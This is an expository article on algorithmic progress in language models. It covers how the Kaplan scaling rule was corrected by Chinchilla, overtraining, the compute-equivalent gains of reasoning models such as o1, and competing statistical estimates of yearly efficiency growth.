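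### The test against Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute budget as Gopher. Both models had 80 layers, but Chinchilla's were half as wide.

Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. It did better than Gopher in 51 of the subjects and worse in four. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another benchmark, it averaged 65.1%, against 54.4% for Gopher. In 2021, 73 forecasters predicted on average that the best MMLU score would reach 63.4% by June 2023, and Chinchilla passed that figure 15 months early.

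The comparison was imperfect because Chinchilla also had a slightly different tokenizer and a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), and its larger training set made it more likely that some test text had leaked in. The team therefore ran a smaller, better controlled test at 10^21 FLOP. They trained a model of 4.74 billion parameters, close to the size the Kaplan rule recommends, and one of 2.80 billion, close to the size their own rule recommends, with the same batch size, learning rate and proportions. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

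The loss formula gives a rough estimate of the gain from the better split. With the paper's constants, Gopher's reducible loss is 0.05 from limited model size plus 0.25 from limited training text. A model with the best split would match that total using about a quarter of Gopher's compute, a compute-equivalent gain of about 4.

But the constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the paper's charts and found that the formula fitted them badly. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had biased the constants further. Confidence intervals as narrow as those reported would have required over 600,000 experiments, but the Chinchilla team had probably run fewer than 500. After correction, the formula agrees with the other two methods, and the estimated gain over Gopher falls to about 2. The allocation rule has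 held up well, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed it after perturbing the original analysis.

The gain also depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the gain from switching rules, which gives 1.0 at 10^19 FLOP, 1.8 at 10^21 and 14 at Gopher's budget. The last figure is high partly because they leave out the adjustment for batch size, so their version of the Kaplan rule gives a model of about 800 billion parameters, much larger than Gopher. The gain stays close to 1 at small budgets and then rises, so it is not a simple power law, although both rules give power laws for model size. They credit this correction with a much smaller share of total progress than the move from LSTMs to Transformers.

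### Why the first rule was wrong

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the error and then removed it in steps. They analysed over 900 training runs of models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. These are their results on one of two datasets. Each change is added to the previous ones except where noted.

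| Change | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Reproduce the original set-up | 0.84 |
| Count the compute of the final layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimiser for each model size, with no decay | 0.50 |

The starting value is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues first measured an exponent of 0.88. They knew their batch size was too large for small models, so they calculated a lower exponent to correct for this.

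The largest error came from parameters that Kaplan and colleagues did not count. They excluded the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers, and the final layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary. They did so because the trends then looked cleaner across models of different depths. The omission barely matters in a large model, but in the smallest models that Porian and colleagues trained, leaving out the final layer understated the compute by about 90%.

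Leaving out embedding parameters made the best model size appear to grow too quickly. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, estimated that a Transformer with N counted parameters has about 47,491 · N^(1/3) uncounted ones. A model with 10 million counted parameters has about 10 million more in its embeddings, while a model with 80 million has only about 20 million in its embeddings, so the counted size grows eightfold when the true size grows fivefold.

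Pearce and Song then took the Chinchilla loss formula, counted parameters in the original way, without embeddings, and simulated models over the original range of sizes. This gave an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which version of the constants they used, whereas the same formula gives about 0.5 when all parameters are counted. They confirmed this by training five tiny models, the largest with 4.6 million parameters, and found an exponent of 0.74 without embeddings and 0.49 with all parameters.

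The warm-up introduced another error. During warm-up, at the start of training, developers usually raise the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, gradually. Kaplan and colleagues used the same warm-up of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. A small model on a small budget should have finished training at about that point or earlier, so it had to read more text than was otherwise best to get past the warm-up. Models on larger budgets needed less extra text, so as budgets grew, the best amount of text seemed to increase too slowly and the best model size too quickly.

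The fixed batch size had a similar effect. Each update used about 524,000 tokens, so the best small models received only a few hundred updates.

Hoffmann and colleagues had instead blamed the learning rate schedule, which the original experiments set for 130 billion tokens even in comparisons that stopped much earlier. Matching the schedule to the length of each run reduces the loss, but it lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and Porian and colleagues eventually reached 0.50 with a constant learning rate. Hoffmann and colleagues had thus corrected the rule without finding the main reason it was wrong. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still attributes the error to measurements taken too early in training, an explanation that fits poorly with these experiments.

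### What the error cost forecasters

The Kaplan rule appeared in January 2020 and the correction in March 2022. In between, any developer could have trained a better model with the same compute, and without a new architecture or chip, by making the model smaller and training it on more text. A forecaster who watched only for a successor to the Transformer would have missed this gain, and one who assumed that laboratories already used their compute well would have had no reason to expect it.

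Finding the correction would have taken little compute. The final experiment by Porian and colleagues and the tuning behind it used a total of about 3.6×10^20 FLOP, around 0.1% of GPT-3's training compute. They knew what they were looking for, but even the direct comparison at 10^21 FLOP would have used well under 1% of GPT-3's compute for both runs.

Porian and colleagues found that their first, flawed curve of loss against compute almost overlapped with the final one because two errors nearly cancelled. The long warm-up and large batches made small models perform worse than they should have, while leaving some compute out of the count made them appear to need less of it. A forecaster could therefore have predicted loss fairly well at these scales from experiments that gave the wrong optimal model sizes.

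There were other signs of trouble. Kaplan and colleagues noted that Hestness and colleagues had found the opposite pattern in 2017, with data growing faster than model size, though that study had not optimised for compute. They also noticed that their formulas contradicted each other at large scale, where the predicted loss would fall below what such a slowly growing dataset could support. They estimated that this would happen at roughly 10^24 FLOP and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of about ten, and suggested that this point might mark the best performance a Transformer could reach. Gopher's budget was already within that range. In hindsight, the contradiction looks more like evidence that Kaplan and colleagues had allowed too little data.

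The same caution applies to the corrected rule. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight curve in their results, so fits to their smallest models gave different predictions from fits to their largest. They suggested the best models at very large budgets might be even smaller than their rule implies. They also had only two comparable runs at Gopher's scale and none at intermediate scales.

### Why developers now exceed the rule

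The Chinchilla rule minimises loss for a given amount of training compute. It ignores the cost of running the model afterwards, which rises with every token the model reads or writes. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) added this cost and found that a developer expecting about a billion requests should train a smaller model for longer.

By the corrected loss formula, a model with 35 billion parameters would need about 3.6 trillion training tokens to match Chinchilla's loss. That is 2.6 times as much text as Chinchilla used, and 30% more training compute. The smaller model would need half as much compute for each token it generates. At about two operations per parameter for each token, it would use less compute overall than Chinchilla after generating roughly 2.5 trillion tokens.

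Developers have gone much further than this. Meta trained its 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 2 trillion tokens, or about 290 per parameter, and Google trained its similar-sized Gemma on 6 trillion, or about 860 per parameter, according to *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026). The paper argues for even more training text when a developer plans to sample many answers to each question, because a small model needs little compute for each sample. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues surveyed 257 base models in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026). Among the models that had 1 to 10 billion parameters and used all of them for every token, the median was 1,040 training tokens per parameter, about 50 times the Chinchilla ratio.

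Forecasting results at such ratios requires further extrapolation. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models and found that quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. However, formulas fitted only at ordinary ratios overestimated how much the extra text helped. Overtraining also makes algorithmic progress harder to measure. The 35-billion-parameter model in the example is less efficient than Chinchilla when measured by the training compute needed to reach a given loss, even though a developer with many users would save compute overall by choosing it.

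## Reasoning models: a gain that pretraining loss does not show

The Chinchilla rule lowered the loss that a developer could reach on a given compute budget, so anyone who compared loss with compute could have seen the gain. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, which was far better than its predecessor GPT-4o at mathematics and science, although its pretraining loss was no lower. OpenAI had trained o1 to write out long reasoning before answering, using reinforcement learning, which reinforces a model's successful attempts. Such systems are usually called reasoning models.

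### Training a model to reason at length

A Transformer does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic for each token it writes, so if it answers immediately, it must solve the whole problem within that amount. If it first writes 5,000 tokens of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, it gets 5,000 passes through its layers and can read its earlier steps as it goes.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 learned through reinforcement learning to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change approach when stuck. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm. *o1 a technical primer* infers that o1 has no separate program for searching through possible solutions, and that training made the model better at searching within its own chain of thought.

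The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek disclosed more about its model R1-Zero. During training the model wrote 16 outputs for each question, according to lecture slides from Stanford (2026). In the simplest version of this method, a program gives each output a reward r of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm, called GRPO, then compares each output with the rest of its group:

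A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

If four of the 16 answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right output gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the right outputs and lowers it for those in the wrong outputs. The developer needs questions with checkable answers but does not need worked solutions. R1-Zero's responses grew longer during training as its accuracy rose.

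This changes the training method but not the architecture, so a laboratory can apply it to a Transformer that it has already pretrained.

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, giving each model one attempt per question. On AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, GPT-4o scored 9.3% and o1 scored 74.4%. On MATH, a set of easier competition problems, GPT-4o scored 60.3% and o1 scored 94.8%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the score rose from 50.6% to 77.3%, but the gain varied by subject. Physics rose from 59.5% to 92.8%, while biology rose only from 61.6% to 69.2%. o1's accuracy on AIME also rose smoothly as OpenAI used more compute for reinforcement learning and as it let the model think for longer.

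### Earlier signs

The main techniques behind reasoning models were public by 2022. Google researchers had shown that a large model solves more problems when its prompt contains worked examples to imitate, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. A method called STaR trained a model on its own solutions, mainly those that reached the right answer, then repeated the process with the improved model. The score of Google's mathematical model Minerva on MATH rose from 33.6% to 50.3% when researchers sampled many solutions to each problem and took the most common answer.

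DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) was also a precedent. It learned Go by reinforcement learning and played far better when it could search ahead during a game. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* calls the combination of language models with AlphaGo-style learning a "holy grail" for many leading laboratories. This is an investor's description, written after o1 appeared, but it fits the published research.

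A forecaster in 2023 could therefore have named the direction, but predicting the size of the gain would have been much harder. According to the Stanford slides, the benefit of taking the most common answer levelled off before 100 samples, so a forecaster who extrapolated from Minerva would have expected extra computation at answering time to stop helping fairly soon. Large gains from a single method are also rare. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that laboratories frequently find improvements equivalent to about 1.2 times the compute, sometimes 2 times, and only occasionally 10 times. A forecaster also could not have predicted the date of the first success from how many people wanted to combine the two techniques.

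### A tenfold gain in training compute

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the compute-equivalent gain of o1 over GPT-4o. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark score for OpenAI's GPT models. They then used the curve to estimate how much pretraining compute a GPT model would need to match o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's compute. On GPQA Diamond, the gain was about ninefold.

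They repeated the calculation with other pairs of models, and on MATH's hardest problems and a mock version of AIME. For Anthropic's models, they compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming the newer model was the older one plus reasoning training. The estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value around 10. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

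Ho and Berg call these estimates highly uncertain. They had few models to fit, and the pairs are partly guesswork, since o3, the successor to o1, may have come from GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o. The curve also flattens near the top, so an error of one percentage point at a score of 95% shifts the inferred logarithm of compute about five times as far as it would at 50%. The estimates probably understate the gain, too. Later GPT models had better pretraining methods as well as more compute, but the fit attributes all their improvement to compute, which makes extra compute look more productive than it was.

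Ho and Berg think the gain was plausibly larger than the Transformer's, at least on these benchmarks. The comparison is hard to interpret because the Transformer's gain depends on scale.

The tenfold figure also leaves out the compute needed to run the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generates two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and extended thinking multiplies that by another 10 to 20, for a total of 20 to 60 times as many. Ho and Berg compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking and found that training and longer thinking contributed about equally to the gain. For a tenfold gain, that would be roughly threefold each.

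A rough calculation shows how much this omission matters. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with ten times the training compute has about 3.2 times as many parameters and needs proportionally more compute per token. A reasoning model that writes 20 to 60 times as many tokens would then use 6 to 19 times as much compute per answer as the larger model whose score it matches. Suppose the starting model is Chinchilla's size and normally writes 500-token answers. Reasoning training would save about 5×10^24 FLOP compared with training the larger model, but the longer answers would use up that saving after 1.3 to 4.3 billion questions. A popular chatbot could reach that number quickly if it reasoned at length about every question.

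The gain also varies by task. About 10% of the benchmarks Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement, while most of the others improved by more than five percentage points. Performance barely improved on creative writing and on guessing where a photograph was taken. OpenAI found that human judges did not prefer o1-preview, the early version of o1, to GPT-4o on some language tasks. A likely reason is that a program can check a mathematical answer but not the quality of a story. Ho and Berg found exceptions to this pattern, however, and thought it hard to predict how much scores on a given benchmark would improve.

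### Equal losses, unequal capabilities

In December 2026, Kaplan compared the pretraining loss of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with their capability scores. He was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that laboratories pace their progress using limits based partly on loss. The table gives Kaplan's figures as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 published them in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Faisal's English account, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), has matching numbers.

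| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The losses are comparable only within one company. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code and added its own benchmarks, so these scores don't correspond exactly to the public ones.

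GPT-4o and o1 have equal losses, as they must if OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o's pretrained network. But o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o, and o3 scored 22 points higher with almost no change in loss.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 without reasoning training, shows what better pretraining achieved by comparison. Its loss was 0.028 below GPT-4o's. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, so this was more than a year's progress. GPT-4.5 gained 10 points over GPT-4o but still ranked below o1. It also ranked below o3, which a limit based on loss alone would have allowed while stopping GPT-4.5.

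These comparisons are between finished products, not controlled experiments. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3, but OpenAI may also have changed other parts of post-training. The ranking seems solid. On its public index, Epoch AI puts the versions of GPT-4o at 128 to 130, GPT-4.5 at 137, o1 at 142 and o3 at 147, and the confidence intervals for GPT-4.5 and o3 do not overlap. These scores only partly confirm the ranking, because Anthropic's index reuses much of Epoch AI's data.

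Kaplan, as quoted by Faisal, thinks loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. A forecaster with access to OpenAI's losses could have expected GPT-4.5 to be more capable than GPT-4o, but would have had no warning of o3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. Someone who tracked only pretraining efficiency would have seen almost no progress in those years.

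Adding up training compute would not have corrected the mistake. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but scored 13 points higher on the public index, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI's survey found that no published estimate of algorithmic progress fully captured improvements in post-training, and that laboratories disclose too little about post-training compute to establish a trend.

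### Faster growth from 2024

The change did show up in benchmark results. Epoch AI compared two years of growth in the best score on its index with the previous two and found a 90% acceleration in April 2024. In a separate series from METR, a research organisation, growth in the length of tasks that models can complete sped up by 40% in October 2024.

April 2024 is five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, so reasoning models cannot have caused an acceleration that actually began then. But the date may result from the fitting method. If scores jump and then rise faster, the best-fitting continuous line with a single bend will bend before the jump.

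Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more carefully by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of each of four series and checking how well each curve predicted the later part. On three of the series, including the index and METR's measure, two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described the data best overall. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth series, based on unusual machine learning tasks with only five attempts at working code, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

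The three series that accelerated depend heavily on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, so progress elsewhere may have sped up less. Developers also began to use more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer within the same few months, so the curves do not show how much each change contributed.

### Whether the method needs a strong model

One defence of tracking pretraining is that reasoning methods help only models that are already large enough. The GRPO formula gives a reason to believe this, because if all 16 answers to a question are wrong, every reward equals the group's mean and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that is right 5% of the time gets at least one correct answer in 56% of its groups, but one that is right 0.1% of the time does so in only 1.6%. Similarly, in 2022 chain-of-thought prompting helped only models with around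 100 billion parameters or more, while smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical reasoning.

However, a model does not seem to need to be large to score well. OpenAI's small reasoning models o3-mini, o4-mini and GPT-5 nano score 141, 145 and 140 on the public index, against 137 for the much larger GPT-4.5, though only o4-mini's lead is clear of the confidence intervals. OpenAI may also have trained the small models on the outputs of larger ones, in which case their scores would not show that a small model can learn to reason without a larger one.

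More plausibly, the method requires a pretrained model that already solves some of the problems, whatever its size. The gain would then be close to zero for weak models and large for strong ones, and an experiment on the models of 2019 would probably have made the method look worthless. Loss could help a forecaster judge when models were becoming strong enough. But if GPT-4's loss was already close to GPT-4o's, as OpenAI's figures suggest, a suitable model existed by March 2023, and the loss did not indicate that the jump would come 18 months later.

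## Estimating the rate from hundreds of published models

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated the total rate of algorithmic progress from language models released between 2012 and 2023. It concluded that the training compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, or fallen almost threefold a year. Researchers mostly compare later estimates with this one.

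### Adding time to a scaling law

The researchers, from Epoch AI and MIT, started with the Chinchilla loss formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, and assumed that better methods have the same effect as extra parameters (N) and extra training tokens (D):

N_eff = N · e^(g_N·(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D · e^(g_D·(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is a model's publication date, Y₀ is a reference year, and g_N and g_D are yearly growth rates. Putting these effective quantities into the loss formula gives

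L = E + (A/N^α) · e^(−α·g_N·(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) · e^(−β·g_D·(Y − Y₀))

Two models of the same size, trained on the same amount of text, can now have different losses if their dates differ. Compute is roughly 6·N·D, so effective compute grows at the rate g_N + g_D, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 / (g_N + g_D) years.

The point estimates in the paper's first version work out to g_N ≈ 0.06 and g_D ≈ 0.90. Effective compute then grows by a factor of e^0.96, or 2.6, a year, which is a halving time of 8.7 months. (The paper's own figure, 8.4 months, is the median over many fits to resampled data.) Neither rate is statistically distinguishable from zero by itself, and in the resampled fits one rises when the other falls. Only their sum is fairly stable, so the much larger g_D is not good evidence that nearly all the progress came from better use of data.

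The data came from around 200 papers and from 25 models that the team tested. All the models had a published perplexity on Penn Treebank or on one of two collections of Wikipedia articles, WikiText-2 and WikiText-103. The team chose these test sets because researchers had used them for many years. Of more than 400 models, about 231 had a known date, size and amount of training text. The main analysis used at most three models from any one paper, which removed about 50 of those.

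Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula. To compare them, they fitted each version to all but one of the models in the dataset, predicted the loss of the model left out, and repeated this for every model. Their preferred version has separate constants A and B for each test set, but the same exponents and rates of progress for all three. It also omits E, because the data were too poor to estimate it. Its predictions accounted for about 91% of the variation in the losses of the models left out.

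### From a halving time to a yearly factor

A halving time of T months equals a yearly factor of 2^(12/T), so eight months gives 2^1.5, or about 2.8. The table gives the main results as yearly factors, for both the first version and the version Ho and colleagues published later in 2024 at the machine learning conference NeurIPS.

| Version and fit | Halving time (months) | Interval (months) | Yearly factor | Interval for the factor |
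|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, preferred formula | 8.4 | 4.5–14.3 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 |
| First version, ten best formulas | 7.8 | 1.5–17.6 | 2.9 | 1.6–256 |
| Conference version, preferred formula | 6.1 | 3.3–11.3 | 3.9 | 2.1–12 |
| Conference version, all formulas pooled | 7.5 | 1.7–22.5 | 3.0 | 1.4–133 |

The first version's abstract gives a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months, based on the preferred formula alone. The conference version's abstract gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, which also accounts for uncertainty about which formula to use. The central estimate barely changed, but the range of plausible yearly factors widened from about 2–6 to about 1.5–64.

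The difference becomes enormous over several years. At a halving time of 7.5 months, the gain from 2014 to 2023 is about 22,000-fold, the total the paper reports. At 22 months it would be only 30-fold, and at two months about 2×10^16-fold. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the fastest rates. They point out that no pair of models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold, though they would hardly expect to find one, because few early researchers trained language models with much compute.

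A simpler check gave a slower rate of progress. The team looked for later models that matched the performance of Megatron-LM, a large model from 2019, with less compute. In the conference version, the compute required halves every 11.7 months by this method, or every 16.6 months when the starting point is ALiBi, a later model. This means the compute required falls by a factor of 2.0 or 1.7 per year. The researchers did not rely on this method because few models qualify and the result depends on the starting model.

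Physical compute grew even faster than efficiency, increasing about a million-fold from 2014 to 2023. The team also compared pairs of models and estimated how much each factor contributed to the improvement from one to the other, averaging its contribution over every order in which the factors could have been added. Larger models and datasets accounted for 60–95% of the improvement, and better methods for 5–40%.

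### The Transformer's contribution

To estimate what the Transformer added, Ho and colleagues multiplied the predicted loss by a constant for the 103 Transformers in the data and left it unchanged for the 127 other models, most of them recurrent networks. In the conference version, the best-fitting constant lowers the predicted loss by 5.4%. They estimate that a developer using an older architecture would need 9.6 times as much compute to get the same reduction (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5), because loss falls slowly with compute in their formula. Their estimate in the first version was 7.2 times.

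On a logarithmic scale, a 9.6-fold gain is about 23% of the 22,000-fold total, or nearly two years of progress at the average rate. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a summary of the study, estimates that the Chinchilla rule was worth another 8 to 16 months of progress.

The figure of 9.6 assumes a budget of 10^25 FLOP. At 10^22 FLOP the estimate is 8.4, so the gain hardly changes over a thousandfold range of compute. This is largely because the formula uses a constant multiplier, which does not change the scaling exponents. The fit therefore could not have reproduced the widening gap between LSTMs and Transformers that Gundlach and colleagues later measured. Ho and colleagues also did not control for context length, although Transformers have their largest advantage on long texts.

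### Laboratories of unequal skill

In the formula, the quality of a developer's methods depends only on the date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that this implies Anthropic, xAI and a university group have equally good methods in any given year. If their methods differ in quality, and they choose how much compute to use partly based on that quality, the estimated rate will be wrong.

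Whitfill shows this with a simplified model that has only the data term. Taking logarithms gives

ln L = ln B − β·ln D − β·g·(Y − Y₀) − β·ε

where g is the true rate of progress and ε is the amount by which a laboratory's methods are better than the average for that year. An analyst can see L, D and Y but not ε. Suppose that laboratories with better methods also use more data. The fit then attributes part of their advantage to the data, overestimates β and underestimates g. If the better laboratories use less data, the errors are reversed and progress looks too fast.

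Whitfill finds both patterns plausible. A firm that is good at collecting data is probably good at other things too. But a firm with better methods may be able to release the leading model using less data than its rivals. A simulation used the dates and dataset sizes from the original study and a true rate of 45% a year. A correlation of 0.5 between ε and the logarithm of D lowered the estimate to 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 raised it to 93%. The size of these errors depends on how much laboratories are assumed to differ.

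The published rate may be too high. Ho and colleagues estimated β at 0.04, but experiments that hold the methods fixed put it at about 0.37. Because the rate is calculated by dividing by β, Whitfill's first-pass calculation is that it could be nine times too high. An eight-month halving time would then become six years, an efficiency gain of about 12% a year. He adds that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had already suggested one: about 80% of their models with known compute used between 4×10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, a range in which formulas with quite different exponents have similar slopes. Anson Ho, the study's joint first author, nevertheless calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and accepts it in his 2026 essay for Epoch AI.

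A related problem would remain even if all laboratories were equally skilled. Compute grew as methods improved, so the data contain few old methods at large scale and few recent ones at small scale. Ho and colleagues list this among their study's limitations. Whitfill recommends running experiments that vary compute or methods independently, or using a natural event that changed laboratories' compute without changing their methods.

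### How much firms differ

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated the differences that the earlier study had assumed away. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions. With y as the score and C as training compute, they fitted

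ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79·log₁₀ C + period + developer + remainder

The period term captures progress that all developers share, and the developer term captures any lasting advantage of one firm. The remainder is specific to each model. A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a score, which would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. A firm whose models score 0.79 higher on this scale than others with the same compute and date therefore uses compute ten times as efficiently.

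Shared progress raised compute efficiency 7.5-fold between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. That is about 3.5-fold a year, measured between the midpoints of the two periods. Differences between firms were larger. DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. Efficiency also varied widely within firms. After adjusting for date and developer, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, and on difficult mathematics problems the ratio was 186.

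Some of this may be measurement error, because a mistake in a model's estimated compute directly affects its apparent efficiency. Much of Microsoft's lead probably also comes from its small Phi models, which were trained partly on text generated by larger models whose compute the study does not count. Still, differences this large make it hard to defend the assumption that laboratories are equally efficient. Firms that build smaller models also appeared more efficient, which would cause estimates to overstate progress through the bias Whitfill describes, but the relationship was not statistically significant.

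Mertens and colleagues also conclude that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, but this figure deserves some caution. They report that the compute of the top models in their data grew nearly 5,000-fold, whereas Epoch AI's fivefold yearly growth in frontier training runs would give only about 56-fold over two and a half years. The difference probably arises because the early part of the dataset does not reach the real frontier. Its best model up to September 2023 is Meta's Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had released GPT-4 that March. Its best model at the end is GPT-4.5, which had no reasoning training. Comparing these two models will naturally attribute most of the improvement to compute.

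### Fixed exponents and old test sets

The preferred formula of 2024 also assumes that a year of progress reduces the compute needed by the same proportion at every scale. Ho and colleagues tested versions in which the exponents changed over time, and these predicted models left out of the fitting almost as well, accounting for 88–91% of the variation. One therefore cannot tell from the data whether better methods moved the scaling line down or made it steeper. They warn that some innovations may do little at small scale, and that their results are not good evidence that anyone could now train a tiny model to match a much larger old one.

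Test results are also hard to compare because researchers tokenize and process the text differently and allow models different amounts of context. They may have moved towards procedures that make their results look better, too. Ho and colleagues reply that changes in procedure could not plausibly explain the roughly 10% drop in perplexity from a year of progress. When they adjusted for vocabulary size, the halving time was 8.0 months. Context length matters more, and they roughly calculate that longer contexts reduced loss each year by 10–60% as much as algorithmic progress did. They also could not separate the effect of better methods from that of better training text.

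Perplexity on Wikipedia articles is also far from what people now use models for. Ho told MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, that the approach does not measure progress on tasks such as coding and mathematics. Benchmarks exist for these tasks, but most saturate within a year or two.

### Later estimates

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around saturation with the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which they applied to 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that

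capability = k · ln(compute) + b

where b stands for the quality of a model's methods and data. To find k, they looked at families of models that a developer had trained at several sizes with the same recipe, so that only compute varied. This partly answers the objection that compute and methods improve together. With k fixed, they calculated b for every model and measured how fast it rose among the most capable ones. The averages were k = 0.168 and a rise in b of 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

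The weak point is k, because only three model families, all from Meta, had enough data to estimate it. The second Llama family implies a fourfold yearly gain, and Llama 3.1 implies a 20-fold gain. With statistical error included, the estimates range from 1 to 50. The researchers could not explain why Llama 3.1 was so different.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses METR's time horizon, the length of the software tasks that a model succeeds at 50% of the time. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, ten times the compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The paper uses this relationship to calculate how much effective compute must have grown to produce the historical rise in time horizons, then removes the growth in actual compute. The remaining growth was about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 37.

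They also noticed that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the larger models had less text per parameter. This makes extra compute look less useful than it would with a better balance, which may partly explain the high Llama 3.1 estimate in the *Rosetta Stone* paper. Whitfill and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to adjust for this.

Aaron Scher used the most direct method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025). For each of several scores on a combined benchmark index, he plotted the least compute any developer had yet used to reach that score, then fitted a line to the successive records from 2023 to 2025. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year by the median line and about 60-fold by a weighted average.

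This method needs few assumptions but is sensitive to single models. One underestimate of compute can set a false record, and an inefficient early model makes later progress look faster than it was. At one score level, the estimated rate was 30,000-fold a year. In another example, from Ho's essay, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated to a year, that is a 244-million-fold gain (5^12).

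In the same essay, Ho gives his own best guess of tenfold a year, counting all training compute, including post-training. He stresses that he might give a different number on another day. The table compares the estimates.

| Source | Measure of performance | Gains from post-training | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss on Wikipedia and Penn Treebank, 2012–2023 | Excluded | 3 | 1.5–64 (90% interval) |
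| Whitfill and colleagues (November 2025) | Length of software tasks | Partly included | 3.5 | 2–37 (95% interval) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues (December 2025) | Combined score, most capable models | Partly included | 6 | 1–50 (across three families) |
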